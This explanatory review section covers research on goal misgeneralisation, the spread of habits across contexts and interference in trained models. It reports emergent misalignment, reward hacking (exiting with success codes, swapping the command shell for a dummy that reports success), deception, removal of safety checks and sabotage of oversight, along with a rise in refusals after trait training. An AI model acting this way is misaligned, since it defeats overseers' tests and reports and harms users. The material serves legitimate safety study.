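The Gopher experiment involved no reward. The language model read ten examples that each required two questions, then asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. Shah and colleagues tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 different prompts for each number. It generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, so it had not merely copied the pattern of asking twice. It failed only on expressions with no unknowns, where it should have asked no questions.

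This rules out the simplest kind of fixed routine, but the redundant question could still come from a habit that the prompt created, or from a failure to distinguish expressions without letters from those with them.

Shah and colleagues also give an example in which anyone can read the goal directly. Alice wants an assistant to book flights, and it learns by finding weights on cost, stops and night travel that predict her past choices. She dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. She once chose a non-stop night flight with a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight with a cost of 4. Under her weights, these flights score −10 and −12.

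Weights of +1, −5 and +2 would give the flights scores of 9 and 1, and so predict the same choice. They also predict her other choice in the training data, because both times she cared more about avoiding stops than about cost or night travel. An assistant that learned these weights would choose as if Alice preferred expensive flights and night flights. It would explicitly compare the flights and pick the one with the highest score, so no habit is involved.

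Shah and colleagues extend the term to image classifiers, such as one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Saying that this classifier has the goal of detecting rulers adds little to saying that it relies on them, because it only produces a label and takes no further actions to pursue a goal.

### How earlier training shapes later goals

Most of these agents learned a single task. Language models go through several stages of training, so it matters whether an objective learned in one stage persists through the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes, each with its own training history. Each goal had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents trained on only one goal, while others went on to train on a second.

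Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never belonged to a goal. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ and modelled the probability of choosing it over $B$ as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

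Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly stable preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training. This is good evidence of goals in the behavioural sense, but it doesn't show that a network represents a goal internally, since separate attractions to red things and to crosses could produce the same ranking.

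These attractions depended on the agent's training history. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the attraction to that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

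Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model of learning. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises that sum to a fixed level $c$ and then stops:

$$w \leftarrow w+\frac{c-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

Here $w$ lists the feature values, and $\phi$ has a 1 for each of the goal's features and a 0 for every other feature. With $c=1$ and all values starting at zero, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross then already has a value of 0.5, so training on it splits the missing 0.5 equally between red and cross.

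| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

This resembles blocking in animals. The order matters in the example because the goals share a colour. With a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order.

The full model also allows some features to be more noticeable than others and to affect each other's values. On training histories that Brown and Young held out, its average prediction error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome was equally likely. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, at 0.207, but one that left out the order of the stages scored 0.155. An agent's earlier goals therefore strongly affected its later preferences, but their order usually mattered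 little.

Shape also tended to outweigh colour in these mazes, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent went by colour, pursuing a yellow gem after training on a yellow line. The preference varied with the objects even among Brown and Young's agents. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Brown and Young used a single network design and trained one agent for each history, so other systems may not favour a particular feature as strongly or as weakly as these agents did.

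### From a blind policy to the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tracked a mouse agent throughout its training on an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and equally likely to be in any square in the rest.

The agents typically learned in three stages. In the first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese were. In the second, it headed for the top left corner and passed through the cheese if the cheese was on a shortest path there. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. Each change was fairly sudden, and the policy changed little for long periods in between. The agents therefore kept heading for the corner for much of training, even though the cheese was usually somewhere else.

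In the first stage, the blind mouse eventually reaches the corner from any starting square because the walls stop it from going further. Its moves do not depend on what it observes, so a fixed routine explains everything it does, though an observer who saw only where it ended up might conclude that it wanted to be there. In the second stage, the mouse does respond to the cheese, but on an open grid it is still hard to tell whether it is pursuing the corner or following a rule to move up and left. A wall across the usual route would help distinguish the two, as it did in Langosco and colleagues' mazes.

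Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. In an idealised form of learning, a policy becomes more probable the lower its value of

$$nG+\lambda\log n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts and $G$ is the *regret*, the amount by which the policy's average return falls short of the best possible. $\lambda$ is a measure of the policy's complexity, based on how the regret changes when the network's parameters are varied slightly. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, simple policies are favoured at first and better but more complex ones later. Marty and colleagues' formula for image classifiers involves a similar trade-off.

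Over 25 training runs, the average estimates of $\lambda$ were about 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages. If the third policy's regret were 0.1 lower than the second's, the formula would favour the third policy after about 20,000 rollouts. Real training doesn't follow this idealised process exactly, so Elliott and colleagues used it only to predict that regret would fall in steps while complexity rose. Their agents showed that pattern. On this account, a misgeneralised goal can be an intermediate stage that an agent would leave with suitable training. But if the cheese is always in the corner, corner-seeking already has no regret, so training doesn't push the agent to the next stage.

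#### Inside the network

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues estimated how the complexity of each part of a network would change, at each of these stages, if a particular starting position became slightly more common in training. In the blind stage, most of the complexity was in the last layers. The layers that process the image became important only when the mouse began to respond to what it saw.

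Some starting positions already stood out while the policy was still blind. The cheese was one square from the top left corner, and the mouse was on the adjoining wall, where its usual moves would take it into the corner and just miss the cheese. When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, 67.0% of agents reached the third stage, compared with 91.4% of those with the usual training. When they instead removed the matching positions around the opposite corner, 89.0% reached it.

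So these positions helped the agents progress beyond corner-seeking. Elliott and colleagues think this is because situations without reward influenced the network's parameters mainly through these positions. A simpler explanation is that the mouse narrowly misses the cheese in these positions, so one random step from the corner is enough to earn a reward. The comparison with positions around the opposite corner doesn't rule out this explanation, because those positions don't offer the same opportunity.

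At the start of the third stage, the network seemed to distinguish positions where corner-seeking already worked from those where it didn't. Elliott and colleagues suggest that it had kept a simple routine for the old cases and added a more complex one for the new. They tested this by changing the network's internal signals as if the cheese were on the other side of the mouse, and measuring how large a change was needed to alter the mouse's move. If the old routine had survived, moves towards the corner should have been especially hard to alter in agents that had gone through the corner-seeking stage. But in a set of runs where some agents skipped that stage, the extra difficulty was greater in the agents that had skipped it. This result counts against treating the internal differences as remnants of an earlier goal, although the differences themselves are real.

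### Two policies in one language model

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that could stop answering questions correctly when a label changed. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and multiple-choice science questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After training, the model chose each name about half the time.

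They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

The covariance rule explains why Alice became more common, since only Alice earned rewards under label A. It doesn't directly explain the refusals under label B, because no such refusal occurred during reinforcement learning. They increased because the model had learned to produce them together with the name Alice, and the reward strengthened the name. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of policies $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$:

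$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. If training can change only the weights, it favours the policies that score best in training, regardless of what they do elsewhere. Among policies that score equally well, the one that starts out more common also increases its share relative to the others, as in Geodesic's toy model.

The same thing happened in a version with 20 policies, each of which answered under three of six labels and refused under the others. After training on labels A, D and F, the model almost always used the one policy that answered under all three, and its accuracy under the other labels fell to zero. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions dated after its cutoff. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 moved the model's cutoff forward each time, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027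 stayed at zero because, by design, no policy in the mixture answered them.

The model could answer the same questions under label A, so its refusals under label B were not due to a lack of capability. They resemble a habit triggered by a label more than a goal, since nothing suggests that the model would find another way to avoid answering if it couldn't give its standard refusal. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the artificial labels with two real sets of questions. But they had deliberately taught the models these combinations of behaviour, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training would create them.

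### From small worlds to large language models

In a small simulated world, researchers can state the intended objective exactly, move the coin, and train hundreds of agents with different histories, which nobody can do with a leading language model. The experiments show that correct rewards and varied levels do not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Researchers can also use these known failures to test methods for predicting or preventing others.

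These experiments provide almost no evidence about how often such failures occur. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to fail. They suggest a more informative study in which researchers would vary features that stayed fixed in training and count how many changes cause misgeneralisation. The experiments are also a poor guide to which proxy a language model will learn. If the choice between colour and shape can change from one maze to another, it is unlikely to tell us much about a network that reads text.

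Findings about the learning process are more promising because they don't depend on mice or coins, so researchers can look for the same effects in language models. Old preferences may persist, a familiar feature may block learning about a new one, and simple policies may appear before better ones. Elliott and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the preference for simplicity could explain why reward models often favour long answers and lists, since these models learn from relatively little data.

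Language models also differ from these agents in ways that could make the problem better or worse. A developer can tell a language model that the situation has changed, which wasn't possible with the CoinRun agent when the coin moved. Developers can therefore correct some failures with an instruction, and run a more direct version of the devaluation test. Gopher asked its needless question despite an instruction, but it dates from 2021 and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. However, a language model could also adopt proxies that a mouse in a maze can't represent, such as satisfying whoever marks the answer.

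## How a habit spreads beyond the setting that taught it

A language model uses the same parameters to answer questions about tax, poetry and broken code, so training on one kind of conversation can change its behaviour in others. Developers usually want this *transfer*, because they can't write examples for every request a chatbot will receive. A model that learns to follow instructions in some subjects also follows them better in the rest. Habits can spread the same way, and OpenAI has documented one case from the first complaints to the repair.

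### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, since a single "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless. With GPT-5.4 a few months later, the company and its users noticed an even bigger increase.

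A second analysis showed that the creatures clustered. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts) describing a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere:

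$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

A playful prompt alone might produce a few more mentions of goblins. To check whether training had amplified them, OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with these words higher. Under the covariance rule, such a difference should make the words more common.

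The reward was therefore misspecified. Training under the Nerdy prompt rewarded a fault, the mention of goblins, whereas the harmless tic only accompanied a good method. But OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, so the reward doesn't directly explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt, which suggested that the habit had transferred.

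Later training could also reinforce the habit, because developers reuse models' responses as fine-tuning data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where the habit was strongest, in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so the habit no longer depended on that setting. OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex, its coding agent.

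### How a rare habit can grow by the same factor everywhere

A trait that appears with probability $p$ has *log-odds* of $\ell=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose training in context A moves the parameters in the direction that raises the trait's log-odds there fastest, $\nabla\ell_A$. For a small step, the change in another context B is

$$\Delta\ell_B\approx\frac{\nabla\ell_A\cdot\nabla\ell_B}{\lVert\nabla\ell_A\rVert^2}\,\Delta\ell_A.$$

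The fraction measures how much of the change carries over from A to B. It is 1 if the step raises the log-odds equally in both contexts, and 0 if the trait depends on unrelated parameters in each. It can also be negative, which means training in A makes the trait rarer in B.

Suppose the fraction is 1, and training raises the share of Nerdy responses that mention a goblin from 0.1% to 1%. This multiplies the odds by about 10. If 0.01% of other responses mentioned a goblin before training, the same change in log-odds raises their share to about 0.1%. When a trait is rare, adding the same amount to its log-odds in two contexts multiplies its rate by about the same factor in both. The absolute rise is ten times larger under Nerdy, so most of the new goblin mentions appear there even though the habit has transferred completely.

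These rates are invented, and OpenAI has not offered this calculation as its explanation. But it fits both of the company's main observations, the heavy clustering under Nerdy and the near-equal relative rise elsewhere. The factors are nearly equal only when the trait is rare. If half the responses in a context already had the trait, the same change in log-odds would raise its share to 91%, less than double.

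Transfer can also be partial. Suppose the log-odds in each context are the sum of a shared number and a number specific to that context, and training in A raises both equally. Only half of the change then reaches B, where the share of goblins grows from 0.01% to about 0.03%. In this simple model, the near-equal rises would mean that almost none of what the model learned about goblins was specific to the Nerdy prompt. That is plausible if nothing in the other contexts discouraged goblins. They earned no reward outside Nerdy, but there was probably no consistent penalty either, so an increase caused by shared parameters could persist.

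Researchers have found something much like the shared number inside trained models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on narrow material such as invented facts about baking cakes. It compared each model's internal signals before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random web pages. Even on this random text, the average difference reflected the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers amplified the difference in the cake model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced something closer to a baking manual.

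The paper suggests the cause may be a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so a network could reduce its errors by always favouring that subject, without learning when it was appropriate. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data mostly removed the bias, but sometimes the model then learned the intended material less well.

### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

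A habit can spread to a new setting unchanged, as when a model mentions goblins in a conversation about spreadsheets. In other cases, the behaviour that appears in the new setting looks nothing like the behaviour that training taught.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. The answers contained security vulnerabilities that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

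According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational examples contained nearly the same code as the original insecure examples, so the code alone could not explain the effect.

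Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonishly wrong advice.

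All of these models learned by imitating example answers. Another model wrote the bad advice after being told to give wrong answers, so the advice may have carried many small traces of those instructions. To test a training signal that carries less information, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in one subject. The models again became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is a single number and can't contain a description of a malicious character, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

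How far the misalignment spreads depends on what else is in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, as were 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

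The same happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With an instruction to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was 22.3% even when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. The ordinary conversations seem to have taught the model where not to misbehave, but the behaviour triggered by the formatting instruction remained much worse than anything in the training data. An evaluation that uses only ordinary questions would miss this behaviour.

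### Does cheating on tests lead to worse?

Developers wouldn't deliberately train a commercial model to write insecure code, but they do sometimes reward cheating by accident. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in a grader to earn reward without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that exits with a success code before any tests run.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned such tricks went on to misbehave much more widely. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The model first learned about the tricks from its prompt or from training on synthetic documents that described them. It then learned to use them through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. Afterwards it also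 misbehaved on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the misconduct was strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests, and included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

Other teams have found less spread. Wang and colleagues had earlier tested an o3-mini model that learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored zero for misalignment on their main test, but it became more deceptive, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. It was also more willing to remove safety checks when they conflicted with its assigned objective.

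In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published a replication with openly available models. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but the wider effects were inconsistent. In the runs that used synthetic documents and then reinforcement learning, average misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The highest score came mostly from one test, Frame Colleague, where the model misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 2.5% to 5.5% on three others.

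Some of the misconduct may have had causes other than the rewards. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began. A control model given the same training with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned. However, when Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models directly on insecure code, its score rose by only about 4 points, so these models may be less prone to emergent misalignment than Claude or GPT-4o.

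Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and the hints, so their models had to discover every exploit themselves. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and once replaced the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. The cheating carried over to unfamiliar tasks, particularly coding tasks and others where it was easy to guess what would score well. Yet both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, except for one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too.

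| Study | Models | How they learned of the exploits | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Synthetic documents or prompt | Strong on all tests |
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini | Found during training | None on the main test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Synthetic documents, prompt or both | Inconsistent, often driven by one or two tests |
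| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Found during training | Almost none |

The choice of model can't fully explain these differences, because Yudelson and Ivanov found that both of their models became misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of insecure code. The documents may matter, since they might lead a model to group many separate tricks together as one kind of misconduct. But Anthropic also found misalignment when it mentioned the exploits only in the prompt. Alternatively, a model that needs many different tricks may learn them as a set of techniques, without coming to behave like a cheat in general.

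A reader of the study suggested testing the models with prompts that look like coding tasks, where conditional misalignment might appear. Given the fishing trips and Python strings, the lack of such a test is a serious gap. Another reader said that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies overstate how common the effect is. Cheating on coding tasks clearly spreads to other coding tasks, but researchers do not yet know which conditions make it spread to worse behaviour.

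### Shared parameters or a familiar character

Two explanations could account for these broad effects. The first is *general coupling*, in which training changes parameters that many behaviours share, so the behaviours change together as a by-product. The log-odds calculation is a simple version of this explanation. The second is that training changes which *persona*, or character, the model plays, and the model takes on that character's other behaviours too.

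*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the second explanation in detail. To predict the next word of novels, speeches and online arguments, a model has to learn how people of many kinds talk and behave. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies users see. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. They cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states. The bird names and the statement have little in common except that someone in the nineteenth century might have written both.

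The persona explanation resembles updating on evidence. Suppose a model initially considers the Assistant 999 times more likely to be careful than malicious, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one to insert a vulnerability that nobody asked for. Three such examples multiply the odds of malice by 1,000, making the two characters about equally likely. If the user has asked for vulnerable code to show to a class, either character would supply it, so the odds don't change. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the educational control could produce such different results with almost the same code. The same reasoning motivates *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts.

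The Alice and Bob experiment with Gemma worked similarly, but it used characters the researchers had created instead of the characters from pretraining that the persona explanation relies on.

Nadaf identifies several points on which the explanations disagree, and the educational control adds another:

| Question | General coupling | Persona selection |
|---|---|---|
| Did the link between the behaviours exist before fine-tuning? | Not necessarily | Yes, as a character the model already knew |
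| Does the apparent intent behind the training data matter? | Little, if the text is nearly the same | A great deal |
| What if a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects? | The effect should be no stronger, and perhaps weaker | It should be stronger, because the evidence of bad character is broader |
| What if researchers block the model's representation of the character during training? | The behaviours should still spread by other routes | The spread should stop |

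#### Evidence for a character

Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's internal signals into many features. They identified the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that controlled misalignment most strongly responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

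Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results with four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf ran a more direct test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the network's internal signals reflected who was supposed to be speaking. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed it throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random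 set of directions of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the difference to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

This is good evidence that the network already had a representation of a reckless speaker before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning used it. It is weaker evidence that only the broad effect depends on that representation, because the treated model also stopped giving the bad advice it was training on. The removal may have prevented the model from learning the narrow lesson, which would also explain why no broader habit appeared.

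#### Evidence that the character is not enough

Other results from the same study fit the persona explanation less well. Nadaf measured how the first step of fine-tuning changed the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code shifted it slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose, as the persona explanation predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the shift they shared, and ordinary harmless conversations shifted the preference further in the same direction than insecure code. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational code, which reverses the original finding, though with a smaller model. Dubiński and colleagues also found substantial misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on the educational version, provided the test prompts contained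 cues from the training prompts.

Spreading the bad data over more subjects also gave a mixed result. Nadaf found that, with the total amount of data fixed, data from four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers by more than the sum of the changes from each subject separately. The extra effect was about a tenth of the total, and it became negative when the measure also included well-behaved answers. In the answers the model actually wrote, the misalignment rate was not reliably higher for four subjects than for one.

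A single villainous character does not seem to take over the model. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona explanation doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it can account for everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart, in which case the model might behave badly without having adopted any particular character.

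Real mistakes have also had less effect than invented ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong mathematics answers and vulnerable code written by people, misalignment stayed below 1% in the models that still wrote coherently, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. This is consistent with the persona explanation, since people who make honest mistakes aren't usually malicious. It also suggests that experiments with invented bad advice exaggerate the danger from ordinary errors in training data.

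*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found signs of both mechanisms in one reward model. The study fine-tuned the model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject, with the harmful answer marked as the better one, and the model came to prefer harmful answers in seven other subjects. Part of the internal change brought the model's representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, and this happened whatever the training data contained. Only harmful data then moved the harmful answers to the side that received high scores. The first change looks like general coupling, while the second depends on the content, as the persona explanation would predict.

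The explanations also overlap. A persona is a set of internal signals that many contexts share, so persona selection can be seen as coupling in which pretraining has determined what goes together. The difference matters most when predicting which behaviours will appear. Simple coupling is enough to explain the goblins, where the trained words turned up in new places. If the Nerdy character had spread, its other mannerisms should have increased by a similar amount, but OpenAI's figures cover only the creature words. A model's praise for Nazis after training on code is much harder to predict without the idea of a character.

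### Training that spreads good behaviour

If bad behaviour in one subject can spread to others, good behaviour might do the same. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that called for them. In one, a user who has lost the data from a laboratory experiment needs a report in 45 minutes.

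Conversations like these made up 5% of the training data for one model, which was rewarded for showing the desired trait. The other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained only on standard data, with the same amount of computation. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

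To test how far the effect could spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with the 5% drawn only from conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one, it faced programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on the questions used to measure emergent misalignment rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance.

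The conversations alone did not produce these gains. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly. Greater caution explains some of the change, since the trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on questions that neither model refused, the trained model did better in 19 of 20 tests.

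The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues fit either explanation, though they started from the persona one. Telling a patient that a study doesn't exist and telling a programmer that a test can't pass are both honest, so a single trait may have spread to new subjects, as with the goblins. They acknowledge that their tests may share such traits with the training data, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. The tests also don't all seem to measure one underlying goodness. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was only 0.107, which is above chance but weak.

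The training also seemed to limit the spread of bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the trained model and an earlier model on harmful medical advice, and both became worse at answering health questions. On the general misalignment test, the earlier model's score fell by 0.36 and the trained model's by 0.08. However, the earlier model had had no reinforcement learning, so a long period of standard training might have given the same protection.

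## How habits get in the way of other objectives

*Interference* occurs when behaviour or learning that belongs to one objective causes a loss on another. It can happen while a policy is learning, if practice at one task undoes or prevents progress on another. It can also happen while a policy is acting, if a habit replaces the behaviour another objective requires. After months of fetching parcels, the robot may no longer be able to water plants, or it may still be able to but drive to the red door instead. It needs to practise watering again in the first case, but in the second, more practice may not help unless something also weakens the habit.

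### Gradients that point apart

Imagine a policy with only two parameters. Let $h$ be the direction of parameter change that raises the reward for fetching parcels fastest, and let $g$ be the same for watering plants:

$$h=(3,1),\qquad g=(-1,2).$$

A small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ changes the watering reward by about $g\cdot\Delta\theta$. If training takes a step of $0.1h$, the parcel reward rises by about $0.1\times(9+1)=1$. The watering reward changes by about $0.1\times(-3+2)=-0.1$, so the robot gets slightly worse at watering while it practises fetching. The dot product $g\cdot h$ is negative here, and the same kind of dot product determined how far the goblin habit would spread from one context to another.

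Both tasks can still improve if the robot practises them together. A step of 0.1 along $h+g=(2,3)$ raises the parcel reward by 0.9 and the watering reward by 0.4, so each task reduces the other's gain by only 0.1. The danger is greater when one task earns much more reward than the other. If parcels earned ten times as much reward, $h$ would be $(30,10)$, and a step of 0.1 along the new $h+g$ would lower the watering reward by 0.5, even though training rewards watering.

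Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, looked for conflicts between training objectives in language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on general chat, where a reward model scored them. In Llama, the gradients for the two tasks often pointed in opposing directions. Training on a mixture of the tasks also produced weaker models than training on one task. Even when mathematics made up 90% of the mixture, Qwen did worse at it than a model trained only on mathematics.

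To test whether the conflict was responsible, they removed the part of each gradient that opposed the other. In the two-parameter example, this replaces $h$ with

$$h-\frac{h\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g=(2.8,\,1.4),$$

which has a dot product of zero with $g$ and so leaves watering alone. Cai and colleagues made this correction separately in each part of the network. The average score across all their tests rose from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama and from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen. Chat improved most, while mathematics barely changed, so the conflict seems to have mainly held back chat.

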